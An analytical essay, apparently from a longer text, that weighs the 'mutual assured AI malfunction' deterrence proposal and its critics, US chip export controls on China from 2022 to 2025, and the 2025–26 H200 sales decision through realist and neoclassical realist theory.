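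Inspection would help states monitor their rivals, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand it. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must know what its rival is doing to make a believable threat, but would get inspections only after the threat had worked. Spies could provide that knowledge before inspections begin. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and they expect deterrence to begin with espionage and develop into agreed inspection.

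Deterrence would then depend on security staying poor. For people who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see into each other's projects. American officials who complain that Chinese companies copy American models are unlikely to accept this.

Even a state that saw a rival cross the threshold might have too little time to respond. Abecassis cites the view that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to identify it and act, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. According to Delaney, a very fast recursion would take China by surprise, but a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. MAIM works best between these extremes, when a recursion is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to interrupt.

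Abecassis would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Rivals could observe these more easily and so judge more reliably when to act, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that inspection could support earlier limits. But an earlier limit restricts more civilian activity and addresses a more distant danger. A threat to bomb a chip factory because of what its chips might do in five years is therefore less credible.

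### Whether delay is enough

Sabotage may not do lasting damage. Engineers keep copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last sound copy if an attacker corrupts the model. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. He expects an attack on AI chips to face further obstacles, because different organisations run different kinds of hardware and could switch off the power when they noticed something wrong.

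Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises in which people play the governments of the United States and China. In these games, the two sides have often sabotaged each other covertly, and AI development has continued at a slower pace. He had not seen a game in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped it. He concedes that the sample is limited. The people who design such games also largely decide how much damage an attack does.

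Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about what an attacker could achieve. Frontier training requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government could protect its projects against all this, but doing so would take time and money away from research.

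A delay may be enough for a close competitor. If China trails by seven months, the average gap that Epoch AI estimated, an attack that sets the United States back seven months removes the American lead, provided that China's own work continues. China could attack again if the lead returned. For Russia, which has little prospect of catching up, a delay only postpones the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

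*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a different problem. A state that voluntarily stops its programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 units to the leader and finishing the project would cost another 10. If a successful attack would leave the leader with nothing from the project, continuing is worthwhile unless the rival has at least a 90 per cent chance of success. If the attack would also do 40 units of damage elsewhere, a chance of about 64 per cent is enough to deter the leader. A threat to the AI project alone must therefore be much more reliable than one that also covers other things the leader values.

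Abecassis reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which makes it painful even if it succeeds. He thinks sabotage is not certain enough to stop a determined state from obtaining superintelligence, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is usually less stable than denial.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it does not stop the race. The leader would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer research methods if rivals threatened to sabotage the most dangerous ones. If it fortified its projects and refused inspection, rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it partly abandons the original prediction that the leader would hold back.

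### Attacking a nuclear power's data centres

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. They find that MAIM lacks a clear threshold, visible attacks, identifiable attackers, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether the ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether states could keep control of the technology.

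Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before its owner can use the resulting system. They compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur does not need its forces to survive a first strike, and sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who was responsible.

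The proposal is right that anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation, but it also assumes that early, limited attacks would warn the leader that it had crossed a line, and an anonymous attacker would struggle to send that warning. An American company whose training run failed for unknown reasons might blame its engineers, and even if it suspected sabotage, it would not know whose line it had crossed.

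An attacker whose identity became known would have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and Washington might reasonably suspect this. The vague nuclear threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a successful deterrent weakens their argument, because if it has kept rivals from attacking the power grid, it could also keep them from attacking the data centres that the grid supplies.

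A missile strike would be even harder to threaten. China built its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, so American officials who saw one approaching could not assume it was a conventional strike on a data centre.

The history of attacks on nuclear programmes suggests the same. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. American officials considered striking China's programme in 1963 and 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither government did. Iraq expanded its secret weapons programme after the 1981 attack, which supports the view that sabotage may only delay a determined state.

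This record suggests that China and the United States are unlikely to attack each other's data centres, though it does not rule out an attack. Washington and Moscow could tolerate a nuclear-armed China because they could still deter it. A state that expected its rival's AI to end deterrence altogether would have more reason to risk an attack. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

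Covert cyber operations are the credible part of the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. A government would not have to change its doctrine much to let them interfere with a training run. However, of the threatened forms of sabotage, cyber operations are also the least likely to do lasting damage.

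The gap between the two makes escalation dangerous. Delaney lists possible attacks ranging from cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage, the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes to nuclear detonations high above the United States that would wreck electronics across much of the country. If cyberattacks failed, China would have to let the project continue or choose a more severe attack. Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about its rival's progress.

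In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states would fear a rival's superintelligence even without a theory of deterrence, and that an agreed escalation ladder would at least give states time to negotiate between steps. They also reject the RAND commentary's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state trying to dominate everyone is the aggressor. Defensive realists would recognize this argument, since each side in a security dilemma believes it is defending itself. Americans who thought they were building superintelligence to protect their country would still regard the sabotage as an attack.

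### RAND's model of mutual sabotage

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, June 2026) models the problem as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Both countries would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

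The table gives A's payoffs in a game of this kind. The numbers are illustrative and not Root's. In the last column, both states lose 2 units whenever at least one chooses sabotage, because a hostile race makes accidents and misuse more likely.

| Outcome | Without shared risk | With shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Only A sabotages | 5 | 3 |
| Only B sabotages | 0 | −2 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | −1 |

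Without the shared risk, A prefers sabotage whatever B does, getting 5 rather than 4 if B cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if B does not.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce. Each makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because Axelrod and Keohane had argued that states that expect to meet again can sustain cooperation. Perhaps a wonder weapon makes a single betrayal too valuable. With the payoffs in the table, and no shared risk, cooperation can last if each state gives the next round at least 0.25 of the weight it gives the present one. If a wonder weapon raised the payoff for sabotaging alone from 5 to 20, that minimum would rise to about 0.84.

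The outlook improves when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). These dangers could create conditions for the two to cooperate on non-proliferation. In the last column of the table, if B cooperates, A gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by sabotaging, so it no longer wants to betray B. A still prefers sabotage if it expects B to sabotage, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

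Root's first result only partly supports MAIM. In Root's model, rivals do have strong reasons to sabotage each other. But MAIM is a theory of deterrence, in which the threat of sabotage should usually make the attack unnecessary. In Root's equilibrium, both countries carry out the sabotage and grow more slowly as a result. This is closer to the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, in which each side damages the other's projects and neither stops.

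### Forecast or recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting how states would behave or advising them how to. Delaney's later review concludes that they were doing both and estimates how likely the prediction is to come true. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack American projects and delay them by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

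The figures are Delaney's personal judgements. Raising each by ten points would increase the product to about 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 15 per cent. He also recognises that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. Still, his breakdown shows how much must happen for the prediction to come true. Realism easily explains why China would fear an American monopoly and prepare to disrupt it, but it gives less reason to expect that China would risk war to do so, or that the United States would then give way.

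Whether MAIM is good advice depends on what it would replace. Delaney compares three outcomes: a slowdown negotiated under threat of sabotage, a nuclear war that the threats might cause, and an unopposed American race. How a person ranks them will depend on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how much they think extra time would help make AI safe, and how they feel about sharing the future with China. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes seeking stability through mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

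The measures Hendrycks and Khoja recommend suggest that MAIM is mainly advice. If the leader were already bound to hold back, nobody would need to persuade it to keep its data centres vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States would fortify its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They think this policy is risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on thresholds, and it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory.

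Offensive realism predicts that a leader would choose this second policy if it could bear the risk, because a state that can protect its lead has no reason to leave it exposed. Under defensive realism, the leader might accept some vulnerability if that would calm a frightened rival. MAIM starts from a fear common to both schools, but it is stable only if the leader acts as defensive realists advise.

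## United States chip export controls, 2022 to 2025

A state that controls the chips a rival needs can hold back the rival's AI without an attack by refusing to sell them. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips used to train frontier models, and Chinese companies want to buy them. Both countries gain from each sale, so the United States loses income when it refuses. Accepting that kind of loss distinguishes concern for relative gains from hard bargaining.

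Suppose a year's chip sales would be worth 5 units to the United States and 9 to China. In Grieco's formula, selling gives the United States a utility of 5 − 4k and refusing gives it zero, so it refuses only if k is above 1.25. In Powell's model, the United States would refuse even if it didn't mind China gaining more, provided it expected China to turn the chips into military power that would later reduce its own payoff by more than 5 units. Both schools of realism allow for some refusals to sell, but they disagree about whether these will extend beyond inputs with clear military uses.

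### From a sufficient lead to the largest possible one

The United States announced the principle behind its chip export controls before it issued the rules. At a technology summit on 16 September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the country had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022).

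Suppose American firms make fifth-generation chips and Washington lets China buy anything at least two generations older. When the sixth generation arrives, China may buy the fourth, so the gap stays at two and American firms keep earning money from older products. If Washington instead freezes sales at the third generation, the gap grows to three, then four, unless China learns to make better chips itself.

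The sliding scale suits a state that wants a modest advantage over its rivals, which Waltz thought sensible. Like Mearsheimer's position, the new policy sets no point at which the lead is big enough. However, Sullivan justified the change by the importance of particular technologies and did not say that a larger lead was always safer. The passage also referred to competitors in general rather than to China. The administration later called its approach "a small yard and a high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Defensive realists can cite the narrow scope of these controls in support of their view, while offensive realists can cite their strictness.

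Sullivan also drew a lesson from that year's sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could not only prevent technology transfer but also harm adversaries and, over time, weaken their forces. This gave Washington a reason to use controls to reduce a rival's capabilities.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

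Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule. In late August, it had told Nvidia and AMD that they would need licences to ship certain chips to China, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls* (2022). Officials hailed the rule as a paradigm shift, according to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022).

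According to Hogan Lovells's *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China* (2022), the rule aimed to deny China certain chips and computing technology and to inhibit its ability to make them at home. To restrict China's access to chips, BIS required a licence for those that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. To inhibit domestic production, it restricted the sale of equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories without a licence. DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explains that the controls also covered foreign-made goods that were the direct product of American technology. A Taiwanese factory that relied on American equipment therefore could not simply supply China instead.

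According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the rule on military grounds: it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". But the limits depended mainly on what a chip could do, so they applied to civilian buyers such as online shops as well as to weapons laboratories. That looks like the broad denial that offensive realists expect. Defensive realists can reply that the same chip can recommend films or help design a missile, and that American inspectors cannot monitor how it is used in a Chinese data centre. Jervis would expect even a state that wanted only security to be suspicious in such conditions. The restrictions on equipment are harder to explain this way, since they were meant to stop China from catching up by its own efforts.

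Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of its restricted chips but had slower links between chips. In October 2023, BIS removed the limit on link speed and set new limits on total processing power and on processing power relative to a chip's area, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. BIS also extended the controls to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China, and to foreign branches of companies headquartered in China.

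Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. It had about 15 per cent of the processing power of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the rule came out, but could move data to and from its memory somewhat faster. The H20 was a poor substitute for training large models but worked well for running finished ones, which requires fast memory. Chinese companies bought it in large numbers.

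### A wider rule and a retreat in 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule, the "diffusion rule", which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred, and most others faced national caps, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone would need them to run a copy.

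The AI Diffusion Rule fits Sullivan's principle of seeking the largest possible lead better than any other measure, because it would have limited American chip sales to friendly and neutral countries partly to keep chips from reaching China through them. But its main requirements never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would burden American firms and damage relations with countries in its middle tier. Those countries might also have turned to Chinese suppliers, so a government following Sullivan's principle could also have had reasons to drop the rule.

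In April 2025, the Trump administration tightened controls on China by requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip there. Three months later, Nvidia announced that it would receive licences, and in August it agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was meant to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also connected the sales to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China.

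Lutnick described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. His argument resembled the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned, which let a rival buy older or weaker products as long as the United States stayed ahead. Offensive realists can partly explain the decision to allow sales by pointing to China's control of rare earths, because their theory predicts denial only where it hurts the rival more than the state imposing it. The 15 per cent payment is harder for either school to explain, because a fee would not reduce any danger the chips posed to American security, and without such a danger the government had no security reason to restrict them.

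In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they owned at least half the shares. In November it suspended the rule for a year under a truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, in which China suspended its newest controls on rare earths. The US government later also licensed sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.

### What American firms lost

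The companies' own reports give the clearest figures, although they mix actual losses with forecasts.

| Measure | What it restricted | Cost reported by American firms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Leading AI chips, advanced chipmaking equipment, and American help to advanced Chinese factories | Nvidia had warned in August that $400 million of sales in one quarter were at risk. Lam Research, an equipment maker, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. |
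| October 2023 rule | The A800, H800 and similar chips, with wider controls on resale through other countries | China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 20–25 per cent to around 5 per cent in the next full quarter. |
| January 2025 diffusion rule | Chips to most of the world, and the weights of leading closed models | The main requirements never took effect. |
| April 2025 H20 licence requirement | The H20 and similar chips designed for China | Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion and estimated $10.5 billion in lost sales over two quarters. AMD took a charge of about $800 million. |

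These sums are substantial, but the actual sacrifice was smaller. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later. Its worldwide revenue grew from $27 billion to $130.5 billion over the same period. Nvidia could not make enough of its best chips to meet demand, so it could sell many of those it withheld from China to other buyers. It had designed the H20 for Chinese buyers and could not redirect it in this way, so the April 2025 requirement was the clearest case of an American loss.

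Lam Research earned 42 per cent of its revenue from China in the financial year ending in June 2024, largely because Chinese factories were buying equipment to make older kinds of chips, which the rules still allowed.

A study of export controls on Chinese companies more generally, led by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that affected American suppliers lost about 2.5 per cent of their stock-market value around the announcements, or $130 billion in total. Investors may have overestimated the damage, but the suppliers' profits and employment also fell, and the study found little sign that they replaced their lost Chinese customers. The US government was therefore willing to impose some losses on American firms, but because other customers wanted the chips, it never had to decide how much it would give up without them.

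### Chinese access to computing power

A gap in the 2022 rule let the Chinese developer DeepSeek train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rule. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. If he was right, the controls kept DeepSeek from buying computing power that it could afford.

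*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset of large AI systems, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners had reasons to hide their systems. American companies were also spending far more on data centres, so the export controls account for only part of the gap.

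Smugglers supplied some of what China could not buy legally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been H100s, they would have had as much processing power as about 935,000 H20s. Estimates of smuggling are necessarily rough, but even the median is too large to treat as minor. The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 requirement. Chinese companies also rented chips in Malaysian data centres, and renting chips abroad often broke no American rule.

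Domestic production was a weaker substitute. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, though as an official defending the controls, he had some reason to give a low figure. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million Ascend components for Huawei, which had obtained them through other companies in breach of the rules. Part of China's apparent domestic supply therefore came from Taiwan. In December 2024, BIS also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, which Chinese factories found hard to replace.

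### Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the controls a failure that pushed China to develop its own chips. He has a commercial interest, but the argument is reasonable. A Chinese company that can buy the best American chips has little reason to help Huawei improve a worse one. Once it can no longer rely on American supplies, its orders pay for Huawei's research. Beijing also started a new state chip fund in 2024, worth 344 billion yuan, about as much as the previous two funds together.

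Supporters of the controls reply that China had already decided to become self-reliant. It created the first of these funds in 2014 and set targets for domestic chips in 2015. By the summer of 2022, before the October rule, the Shanghai manufacturer SMIC was shipping chips made with a fairly advanced 7-nanometre process. On this view, the controls took away equipment that China would have used to catch up faster.

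The two sides are partly describing different rules. Restrictions on chips increase demand for Chinese chips, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment make those chips harder to produce. The chip restrictions began to work at once, but the equipment restrictions left large gaps. Chinese firms spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from about $28 billion in 2022, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of that equipment was for older chips, though some of it can also be used to make advanced ones. The United States might have slowed Chinese production more if it had stopped these equipment sales before restricting chips.

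Market share is a poor measure of whether the controls held China back. Suppose that without controls China would add 1,000 units of AI computing power in a year, 50 of them from domestic chips, and that with controls it adds 400, 100 of them from domestic chips. The controls would have doubled domestic output and raised its market share from 5 to 25 per cent, but they would also have cut China's new computing power by 60 per cent. Huang and Sullivan can therefore both be right, Huang that the controls helped Huawei and Sullivan that they held China back.

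Which effect matters more depends largely on timing. A shortage of chips now could be decisive if transformative AI arrives within a few years, but a wait of fifteen years would give China time to build a chip industry that American rules cannot restrict. The evidence up to November 2025 suggests that the controls reduced China's computing power, but nobody can observe how fast its chip industry would have grown without them.

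China's reaction to the H20 reversal added to the doubts about American leverage. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025. Lutnick's plan to keep China dependent on American technology could work only if Beijing allowed the purchases, and by then Beijing was willing to give up some computing power to avoid that dependence.

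### Earlier evidence on relative gains in trade

Long before the chip controls, Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) looked for this kind of behaviour in American policy toward Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Mastanduno expected concern for relative gains to grow as American economic dominance and the Soviet threat declined. He found clear signs of it in the policy debates, but it did not always decide the outcome. The United States tightened the terms of a joint fighter project and pressed Japan to open its government market for satellites. But the White House declined to support a major programme for high-definition television, partly because senior officials disliked the government choosing industries to promote.

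Mastanduno's mixed result on American policy toward Japan resembles what happened in 2025, when the United States worried about China's gains but still withdrew some of the policies that would have limited them. But Japan was an American ally, and American manufacturers stood to benefit from tougher treatment of their Japanese competitors. That policy could therefore have reflected a wish to help those manufacturers as much as fear of Japan's future power.

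Liberman (1996) argued in *Trading with the Enemy* that earlier studies had failed to separate policies meant to increase security from those meant to increase prosperity. The chip controls are clearer evidence of a security motive than the Japanese cases, because the government defended them on security grounds while Nvidia and other leading American firms opposed them and lost sales.

Liberman studied Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, two cases in which a state traded with a country it would later fight. He concluded that relative economic gains matter little when there are several great powers. States can then change allies, so cutting trade with one rival may not make a state safer. He also thought that trade between the states that most threaten each other tends to produce small relative gains, and that economic conflict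 can make a rival more dangerous. The United States did cut off most of Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, but in response to Japanese expansion, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months later.

His prediction does not easily apply to frontier AI, where only two states are close to the lead. Other suppliers might still have undermined the American rules, but Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023. Liberman's warning about economic conflict has proved more accurate. China answered American restrictions with limits on rare earths, which had helped lead the United States to suspend one of its rules by late 2025.

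Governments also have to consider what their voters will accept. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested whether Americans want their country to gain more than its trading partners. In December 2013, they asked 2,350 people whether they supported a trade policy. Each person was randomly told that the policy would create jobs in both countries, create jobs in the United States but cost the partner jobs, or do the reverse. Average support on a four-point scale was 2.78 and 2.74 in the two versions in which Americans gained. The difference could easily have been due to chance, so the average respondent did not seem to care whether the partner gained or lost jobs.

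The average combined respondents with opposite preferences. People who scored above the median on a measure of support for hierarchy between groups preferred the policy under which the partner country lost jobs, as did the half of the sample who had said in an earlier survey that trade helps one country's employment and hurts the other's. Those who scored below the median on hierarchy preferred the policy from which both countries gained. *Motivations for Choice*, an earlier study of how people weigh relative gains, similarly found that the importance of these gains depends on a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. These findings fit neoclassical realism better than a theory in which anarchy makes everyone worry about relative gains. Structural realists can reply that their theory is about governments, which, unlike survey respondents, are responsible for a country's survival.

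The experiment has two further limits as a guide to chip controls. When the partner lost jobs, respondents tended to believe that the United States had gained more, so some may have preferred that policy because they thought it helped Americans more. Mutz and Kim also kept American job gains the same in the two versions they compared, so respondents didn't have to choose between more jobs at home and a larger lead over the partner, as a government must when it bans a profitable export.

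## H200 chip sales to China and the domestic politics behind them, 2025 to 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, which his administration had stopped Nvidia from selling there eight months earlier. By mid-November 2026, Beijing had turned away most of the H200s, Washington was tightening its rules again, and Nvidia had stopped shipping. The balance of power between the two countries did not change enough in those eleven months to explain all these changes, so neoclassical realists look for the rest of the explanation inside each country.

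### How structural pressure reaches policy

Gideon Rose coined the term "neoclassical realism" in a 1998 review article for *World Politics*. The scholars he reviewed agreed with structural realists that a state's relative power sets the broad limits of its foreign policy. But they pointed out that officials first have to judge how powerful their state and its rivals are, then obtain money and consent at home before they can use their state's power. A state may therefore respond late or badly to a rising rival.

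Norrin Ripsman, Jeffrey Taliaferro and Steven Lobell turned this into a fuller theory in *Neoclassical Realist Theory of International Politics* (2016). They name four things that can alter a state's response: its leaders' beliefs, its strategic culture (settled assumptions about security and the use of force), relations between state and society, and domestic institutions. They argue that most governments will respond in much the same way if a threat is obvious and close and only one response makes sense. Domestic politics has more influence when the threat is distant and several responses are plausible.

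Chip sales fit the second description. American officials mostly agree that China is the main rival, but they do not know when transformative AI will arrive or whether selling chips would keep China dependent or help it catch up. The theory therefore predicts that domestic politics will strongly affect chip policy.

Critics object that neoclassical realism has so many parts that it can explain anything after the fact. A neoclassical realist can attribute a ban on chip sales to the rivalry with China and a decision to allow them to lobbyists. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik argued that realists who add beliefs and domestic interests to their theory give up what made it distinctive.

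To answer the objection, neoclassical realists have to say what they would not expect to see. Their theory would not need its domestic part if policy followed the balance of power regardless of who governed or lobbied, or its structural part if domestic interests decided even the questions that matter most to that balance. For both parts to be needed, domestic interests have to change the timing and terms of a policy while the rivalry limits how far it can move.

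### Why Washington allowed the sales

Trump gave a structural reason for the December decision, saying that the sales would keep American firms ahead of Chinese chipmakers by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025). An offensive realist could accept this reason, since lower demand would hold back China's chip industry. The decision also followed Trump's October summit with Xi Jinping in South Korea, where they discussed China's purchases of American chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). China could still restrict rare earths, so the H200 sales may have been one of the US concessions for the trade truce.

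Press reports had said that the decision rested partly on Huawei's progress with its own AI chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, disputed that progress in a letter described in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He wrote that Huawei had illegally obtained the chip in question from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that its next one, made only in Chinese factories, would probably be worse. If he was right, Washington relaxed its controls just as they were beginning to hurt China, which is the opposite of what offensive realism predicts.

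The domestic explanation starts with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Trump's stated reason for allowing them was close to Huang's case against the controls. Trump also wanted 25 per cent of the proceeds for the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials had objected to the earlier H20 sales as, in their view, trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions.

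It is hard to tell whether Trump believed Huang's argument or simply wanted to please him. The two men were close. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that lawmakers later asked Huang about a reported $25 million donation from Nvidia towards Trump's White House ballroom. According to the committee chairman who questioned him, Huang said the White House had asked for the money and that he considered it an honour to contribute. This is evidence of access, but it does not show that anyone exchanged money for a licence.

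Nvidia also wanted to sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the administration never agreed. The company and the president were the same in both cases, but Blackwell was much more powerful. This is the episode's best evidence for neoclassical realism, because it suggests that lobbying could secure approval only for the older chip. But Trump may have been saving Blackwell for a later bargain with Xi, or he may have feared a revolt in Congress.

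The limit was also looser than the old sliding scale of a couple of generations. In December 2025 the H200 was only one generation behind the best chips Nvidia was selling. It fell two generations behind when the Rubin chips arrived in 2026.

Members of Congress disagreed with the president about how to respond to the same rival, China. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the bill would require licences for chips above one performance level, bar chips above a higher level from sale to countries of concern, and let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. A week earlier, Mast had warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry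 over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post that said it would handicap Trump's ability to position the country against China. Mast presented the bill as support for the limits Trump already had in place. Even if it became law, Congress would struggle to use it against a determined president, who can veto a joint resolution. In an earlier win for Nvidia, negotiators had dropped from the annual defence bill a provision, popular in both parties, that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones.

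Structural realism cannot easily explain why one branch of a government sees a threat that another discounts. For neoclassical realists, the important fact is that the law left the decision to the branch Huang had persuaded.

### The terms of January 2026

The Commerce Department set the terms of sale in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. They would now judge each application for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X, or anything weaker. To qualify, an exporter had to certify that:

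- American customers would not wait longer for their orders, and factories would not divert capacity from chips meant for them
- its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers
- the Chinese buyer would screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips before export.

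Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, so the testing rule meant bringing them into the United States first. The government could then charge its 25 per cent as an import tariff. It probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Revenue can hardly have been the motive, because the sums were small by federal standards. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of sales in a quarter, and 25 per cent of that is $600 million, which the federal government spends in less than an hour.

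The cap on shipments shows concern for relative gains more clearly than any of the other new terms. The bureau wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. How well the cap protects the American lead depends on the measure used.

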